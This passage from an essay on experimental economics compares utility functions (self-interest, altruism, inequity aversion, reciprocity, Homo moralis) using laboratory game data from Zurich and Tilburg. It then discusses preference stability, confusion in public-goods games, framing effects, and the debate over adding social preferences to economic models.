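*Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma* (Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues, 2020) compared six utility functions using the choices of 96 students in Zurich. In the game, one player moves first and the other responds. If both cooperate, each gets 30, and if both defect, each gets 10. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 50 and leaves the other with 5. Before learning their role, the students chose a first move, a response to cooperation and a response to defection. They also estimated how often others would cooperate, and earned more for accurate estimates.

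A selfish person defects whatever the first mover does, as 47% of the students planned to do. Another 38% planned to cooperate only if the first mover cooperated, 9% planned to cooperate regardless, and 6% planned to do the opposite of the first mover.

Cooperating as the first mover is weaker evidence against self-interest, because a selfish first mover could also expect to gain slightly from it. In this group, 47% of responders cooperated after the first mover cooperated, and 16% did so after the first mover defected. At those rates, the first mover's expected payoff is 16.75 from cooperating and 16.40 from defecting.

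A fixed weight on the other's payoff can't explain the 38%. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers one's own payoff by 20 and raises the other's by 25, so it requires a weight of at least 0.8. Cooperating with a defector lowers one's own payoff by 5 and raises the other's by 40, so a weight of 0.125 is enough. An altruist who cooperated with cooperators would therefore cooperate with defectors too.

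The table shows how the functions did. "Conditional welfare" is Charness and Rabin's function without the penalty for misbehaviour, and "reciprocity" includes the penalty.

| Function | Free parameters | Students it fits, eight groups | Students it fits, four groups | Selten's score, four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 0 | 28% | 28% | 0.16 |
| Altruism | 1 | 44% | 40% | 0.02 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 60% | 53% | 0.28 |
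| Conditional welfare | 2 | 82% | 76% | 0.26 |
| Reciprocity | 3 | 83% | 76% | 0.26 |
| Homo moralis | 1 | 83% | 70% | 0.33 |

Students who made different plans could have different parameter values when there were eight groups, but with four groups, those who planned the same responses had to share values even if their first moves differed.

Homo moralis has the highest score, but other models rank first under other methods. When Miettinen and colleagues allowed for random errors and penalised each parameter, conditional welfare ranked first with four groups under one common penalty, and reciprocity ranked first under another. When they gave all 96 students the same parameter values, inequity aversion ranked first, and the best estimates of both the altruist's α and the moralist's κ were zero. Self-interest never ranked first, although it ranked above simple altruism under most methods.

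Cueva reanalysed the same choices by measuring how much each function shortened a description of the data, with a penalty for flexibility, relative to a benchmark that treats all eight plans as equally likely. Homo moralis with random errors shortened the description by about 10%, and conditional welfare shortened it by 0.2%. Self-interest, altruism and inequity aversion all did worse than the benchmark. Even the best function therefore left much of the students' behaviour unexplained. Cueva simplified the comparison by assuming that every student had the same beliefs about others, and left out reciprocity because it was indistinguishable from conditional welfare in this analysis.

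We can also learn little from one game about how strong a motive is. Homo moralis fits the students who cooperated only with cooperators if κ is at least 0.8. These students would then put at least four times as much weight on the imagined payoff as on the real one, which is hard to believe of a third of the students.

### Eighteen games and several motives at once

In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023) had 136 people at Tilburg University play 18 two-person games: six sequential prisoner's dilemmas, six trust games and six ultimatum games. Subjects chose for both roles, knowing they were equally likely to get either, and stated what they expected others to do. Each person's utility function combined their own payoff with a dislike of earning less than the partner, a dislike of earning more, changes in both dislikes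 after the partner behaved well or badly, and the moral concern of Homo moralis.

One of the trust games can distinguish a moralist from an altruist. If the first player does not invest, both get 30. If he invests, the second player can keep the proceeds, which gives her 90 and him 10, or share them, which gives each of them R. Suppose the first player is sure that the second would keep the proceeds. Raising R from 50 to 70 should not affect whether he invests if he is selfish, altruistic or a reciprocator, because he doesn't expect either of them to get R.

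R can affect whether a moralist who would share the money himself chooses to invest. Suppose his κ is 0.25. He moves first half the time, so investing lowers his average payoff by 10, which counts as 7.5 after weighting by 1 − κ. If both players invested and shared, each would get R instead of 30, and he weights this hypothetical gain by κ. The gain counts as 5 when R is 50, so he does not invest, and as 10 when R is 70, so he does.

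Van Leeuwen and Alger report most results for 112 subjects, leaving out 24 for whom the function gave implausibly large estimates. They also grouped subjects into types and estimated each type's preferences from the data. The estimates below are for three types, without the reciprocity terms. A dislike of 0.27, for example, means that each unit of inequality lowers utility by 0.27.

| Share of subjects | Dislike of being behind | Dislike of being ahead | Degree of morality κ |
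|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 36% | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| 17% | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

None of the types is purely selfish, and κ is close to 0.1 for all of them, far below the 0.8 required for Homo moralis in Zurich. A combination of motives can produce the same behaviour with much smaller weights. In the Zurich game, someone of the last type would cooperate with a cooperator mainly because defecting would put him 45 ahead, which would lower his utility by about 21. Giving up 20 to cooperate lowers it by 17, and the imagined payoff adds less than 1.

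Some subjects acted selfishly even though there was no selfish type. In the version with two types, 38% of subjects disliked being behind but did not mind being ahead, and they defected throughout in 84% of their prisoner's dilemmas. When van Leeuwen and Alger chose the best function for each person separately, with a penalty for extra parameters, self-interest was best for 21 of the 112. For 77 people the best function included a dislike of being ahead, and for 21 it included a moral concern.

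They then estimated each person's weights from 17 of the games and predicted that person's choice in the remaining game. Random guessing would be right 20.8% of the time.

| Function | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Self-interest | 48.8% |
| Dislike of inequality | 55.2% |
| Dislike of inequality and morality | 55.5% |
| Dislike of inequality and reciprocity | 59.1% |
| All of these | 58.8% |

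The added terms therefore predict about ten percentage points more choices than self-interest alone. Most of the gain comes from caring about inequality, and most of the rest from reciprocity. The moral term improved the fit to choices already in the data but hardly helped predict new ones. Individual differences mattered at least as much as the terms did, since functions that gave everyone the same weights predicted at most 48.8% of choices.

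The estimated weights also depend on how the value of an extra euro changes with the payoff. In the estimates above, that value is constant. If it instead falls as the payoff rises, the average dislike of being ahead drops from 0.24 to about zero, κ doubles to 0.20, and the function fits better. The moral term then also improves predictions, at least in models where everyone has the same weights or there are two types.

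The reciprocity estimates are harder to interpret. For one type, they imply that people minded being behind less after the partner had behaved badly, the opposite of what a wish to punish would produce. A term can therefore improve predictions even if it doesn't capture the motive it is named after.

The published version, van Leeuwen and Alger (2024), again describes two or three types, all with a moral concern. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) estimated two types under neutral wording and two under market wording, and found some moral concern in all four.

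### Whether people keep their weights

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, tested whether the weights are stable over time. Students in Zurich each made 117 choices between two ways of dividing money with a stranger, and 174 of them faced the same choices again three months later. In some of the choices, the stranger had first done something kind or unkind.

Three types described these students best. About 40% were strong altruists, who would pay 86 cents to give the other person a dollar when they were ahead and 19 cents when they were behind. About half were moderate altruists, who would pay 15 cents when ahead and 7 cents when behind. The remaining 10% would pay 78 cents to take a dollar from someone who was ahead of them. After kind treatment, strong altruists would pay 45 cents for each dollar even when behind, which is enough for them to lend the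 tool in the helping game.

Of the 160 students in the final analysis, 76% belonged to the same type in both sessions. If students had switched at random between types of these sizes, only about 42% would have ended up in the same type. Models with two or four types were much less stable, which is a good reason to prefer the three-type model.

Bruhin and colleagues also used the types to predict choices in ten trust games and two games of reward and punishment. The predictions were better than those based only on personality, cognitive skills and demographic information. They were almost as good as predictions based on separate estimates for each student, although the types required 12 preference parameters and the separate estimates required 640. However, the students who disliked being behind were predicted never to repay trust, and they did repay it when it was not too expensive.

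Earlier studies often classified about half of their subjects as selfish. Bruhin and colleagues suggest that many of these subjects were moderate altruists who looked selfish because the experiments were less sensitive. They would also look selfish in the helping game, because a weight of 0.15 is not enough to make them lend when lending means giving up 3. They would lend if it meant giving up only 1. Self-interest therefore approximates these people's choices reasonably well when helping requires a large sacrifice, but poorly when the sacrifice is small.

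Weights that stay stable within one experiment may not carry over to another. Bruhin and colleagues found no type that disliked both being ahead and being behind, but this was the largest type in Tilburg. This type may also be more common outside universities. Bruhin and colleagues cite a study of 3,500 people in a German internet panel, about two thirds of whom disliked both.

### Why people reject unfair offers

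When a utility function contains several motives, one can change the effect of another. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) shows this for the ultimatum game, in which rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing. In the paper's model, people reject positive offers if and only if they dislike being behind, which amounts to spite in this setting. Morality alone never leads to a rejection, but it can make a spiteful person reject more offers.

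Suppose two players are dividing 10, and the responder loses 0.2 in utility for each unit by which he is behind. An offer of x leaves him behind by 10 − 2x, so accepting is worth x − 0.2(10 − 2x), and he rejects anything below 1.43. If he also has a moral concern of κ = 0.5, the money on offer counts half as much, and he rejects anything below 2.22. His moral concern does not deter him from rejecting these offers, because he would offer more than 2.22 himself, so no offers would be rejected if everyone behaved as he does.

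The added terms could explain why both generous and ungenerous people turn down low offers. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe used the Tilburg data to predict how three types would behave. Two of the types reject some positive offers, and of these, one would give nothing to a stranger who had no say in the division, while the other would give a substantial share. The researchers treat the exercise as mainly qualitative because the predicted rejections are less frequent than those in earlier experiments.

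### What strangers in a laboratory leave out

In all these experiments, people dealt with anonymous strangers. None of the experimenters varied relatedness or group membership, so the results can't show whether a utility function that gives weight to relatives or group members would explain choices better than one that doesn't. Anonymity also removed the prospect of having a favor returned, which explains much everyday help.

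The evidence on synergy is little better. In the Tilburg prisoner's dilemmas, the synergy term d ranges from −40 to 5. In the game with the lowest d, 15% of subjects cooperated with a cooperator, compared with 50% in one of the games with the highest. But cooperating cost 45 in the first game and 5 in the second, so the lower cost alone could explain the difference.

### Cooperation by mistake

Some apparent concern for others may be confusion about the payoffs. In a typical public-goods game, each of four players decides how much to pay into a common pot, and every player gets back 0.4 for each unit paid in. A contributor loses 0.6 per unit, while the other three gain 1.2 in total. An analyst who sees someone contribute will infer a weight of at least 0.5 on the others' payoffs. If the contributor mistakenly thought that contributing would make him money, the true weight could be zero.

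Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West (2013) tested this in *Prosocial preferences do not explain human cooperation in public-goods games*. Some subjects did not know that other people were involved, and thought they were putting money into a "black box" that paid some of it back. They contributed about as much as people who knew they were helping others. Making the benefits to others more obvious reduced contributions.

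In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016), Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and West had people play with computers, which cannot benefit from a contribution. The players fell into the same types as in games with humans, including "conditional cooperators" who contributed more when the computers did. Those who misunderstood the game contributed more, and people could pass the usual control questions without understanding it. The experimenters in Zurich and Tilburg who compared utility functions relied on such questions too, so some of their players may also have misunderstood the game.

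One reply is that both confusion and kindness can lead people to cooperate. James Andreoni (1995) concluded in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments: Kindness or Confusion?* that about half of those who cooperated understood that they could earn more by not doing so. Another reply is that simpler games leave less room for error. Capraro and colleagues point out that confusion about the best choice cannot explain why people give money away in a dictator game, where keeping everything is obviously most profitable. The students in Bruhin and colleagues' study likewise only had to choose between two divisions of money.

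In one prisoner's dilemma in the Tilburg data, 50% of subjects cooperated with a cooperator, giving up 5 to bring the other person 55. In another, only 13% cooperated with a defector, though the amounts were the same. Careless mistakes by selfish people should have produced similar rates, because cooperating by mistake lost them 5 in both games. A fixed altruistic weight does not explain the gap either.

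The gap does not rule out every kind of mistake. People may have learned a habit of matching what others do in settings where matching benefits them, and apply it to strangers and even to computers. Such a habit might fade with experience, as might the rule of thumb that Yamagishi proposed to explain favouritism towards insiders.

### When the options or the words change

A utility function based only on final payoffs cannot explain choices that change when the payoffs stay the same. Capraro and colleagues describe an experiment by John List in which one person had $10, another had $5, and the first could give the second up to $5. About 70% gave something. List then added the option of taking $1 from the other person. Only 20% took the dollar, but giving nothing became the most common choice.

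Someone who prefers giving $2.50 to giving nothing should still prefer it when offered another option he does not want. This holds whatever weight he puts on the other person's payoff, and also for Jaffe's u = f(i, a, e) if its arguments are material benefits. But giving nothing, which looks mean when he can only give, may look decent when he could have taken money instead.

In another experiment, some people paid $1 to avoid having to decide whether to share. A selfish person would have kept the dollar, and an altruist could have given it to the other person. People also cooperate at different rates in the same prisoner's dilemma depending on whether it is called the "community game" or the "Wall Street game".

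Capraro and colleagues conclude that utility has to depend on how people describe their actions as well as on the payoffs. This may be right, but it makes the flexibility objection more serious, because there are far more descriptions than payoffs. To predict choices, a researcher would have to measure in advance how people judge each description, perhaps by asking a separate group which action they consider right.

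### The dispute over changing preferences

Economists also disagree about whether to add such terms at all. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, George Stigler and Gary Becker (1977) advised economists to assume that tastes are stable over time and similar between people, and to explain differences in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes. For example, a person's tastes need not have changed for them to listen to more and more music, because practice may have made listening more rewarding.

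This rule allows a stable weight on relatives, which Becker used in his own model of the family. It is harder to reconcile with a weight on insiders that rises whenever people feel threatened. A follower of Stigler and Becker would ask what the threat changes in the situation, such as how much a person needs allies, and would explain favours by future returns and joint work by its higher payoff. But students in the Zurich experiment differed in their willingness to give when they faced identical choices, and most remained the same type three months later. Prices cannot explain these differences because everyone faced the same ones, so differences in income would have to explain them, including why some students paid to make others poorer.

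Andrew Postlewaite worries that a model predicts little if economists may put any social concern directly into preferences. In *The Social Basis of Interdependent Preferences* (1998), he recommends deriving such concerns from their later effects on a person's own consumption. For example, people may want to be richer than their neighbours because relative wealth affects whom they can marry. Unlike a model with a fixed taste for status, this one predicts that people will care less about relative wealth where it matters less for marriage.

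Postlewaite's method works well for help given to synergistic partners or to a neighbour whose saw the helper will need next month. It also explains favouritism towards insiders who can repay a favour or tell others about it. It has more trouble explaining a gift to a neighbour who is about to emigrate, or the money that Harvard students gave anonymously to friends. Under this method, a parent would help a child in the hope of support in old age, and would stop helping when that hope disappeared.

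Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008) that economic theories are about choices and that only evidence about choices can test them. On this view, brain scans and reports of feelings can neither confirm nor refute a utility function. The evolutionary argument for Jaffe's terms may likewise suggest a function to try, but it is not evidence for that function.

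Their standard allows any of the four terms that changes a predicted choice. A weight on relatives passes because it predicts that people will give up more to help a brother than a cousin. A weight on insiders and a penalty for bad behaviour also pass. A separate term for synergy passes only if it predicts choices that the bonus in the payoffs does not. The moral concern of Homo moralis also passes, since raising R in the trust game can affect a moralist's decision but not an altruist's. To identify this concern, researchers need to know what the player expects his partner to do. Van Leeuwen and Alger asked their subjects about these expectations and paid them for accuracy, so even a strict reader could treat the answers as choices.

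The argument for richer preferences is that self-interest needs extra assumptions too. To explain an anonymous gift, its defenders must suppose that the giver hoped for a return that could not come, or did not understand the choice. Unless they measure these hopes and mistakes, they can explain any gift this way, just as an analyst with too many weights can fit any gift. Estimating a weight in one set of games and using it to predict behaviour in another is a stricter test, because the prediction can more easily be wrong. Experiments have tested weights that depend on who is ahead and on how the partner has behaved in this way. The weights on relatives and insiders still need to pass such a test, for example by using how much a person gives up for a brother and for a friend to predict whom he will help in a different game.
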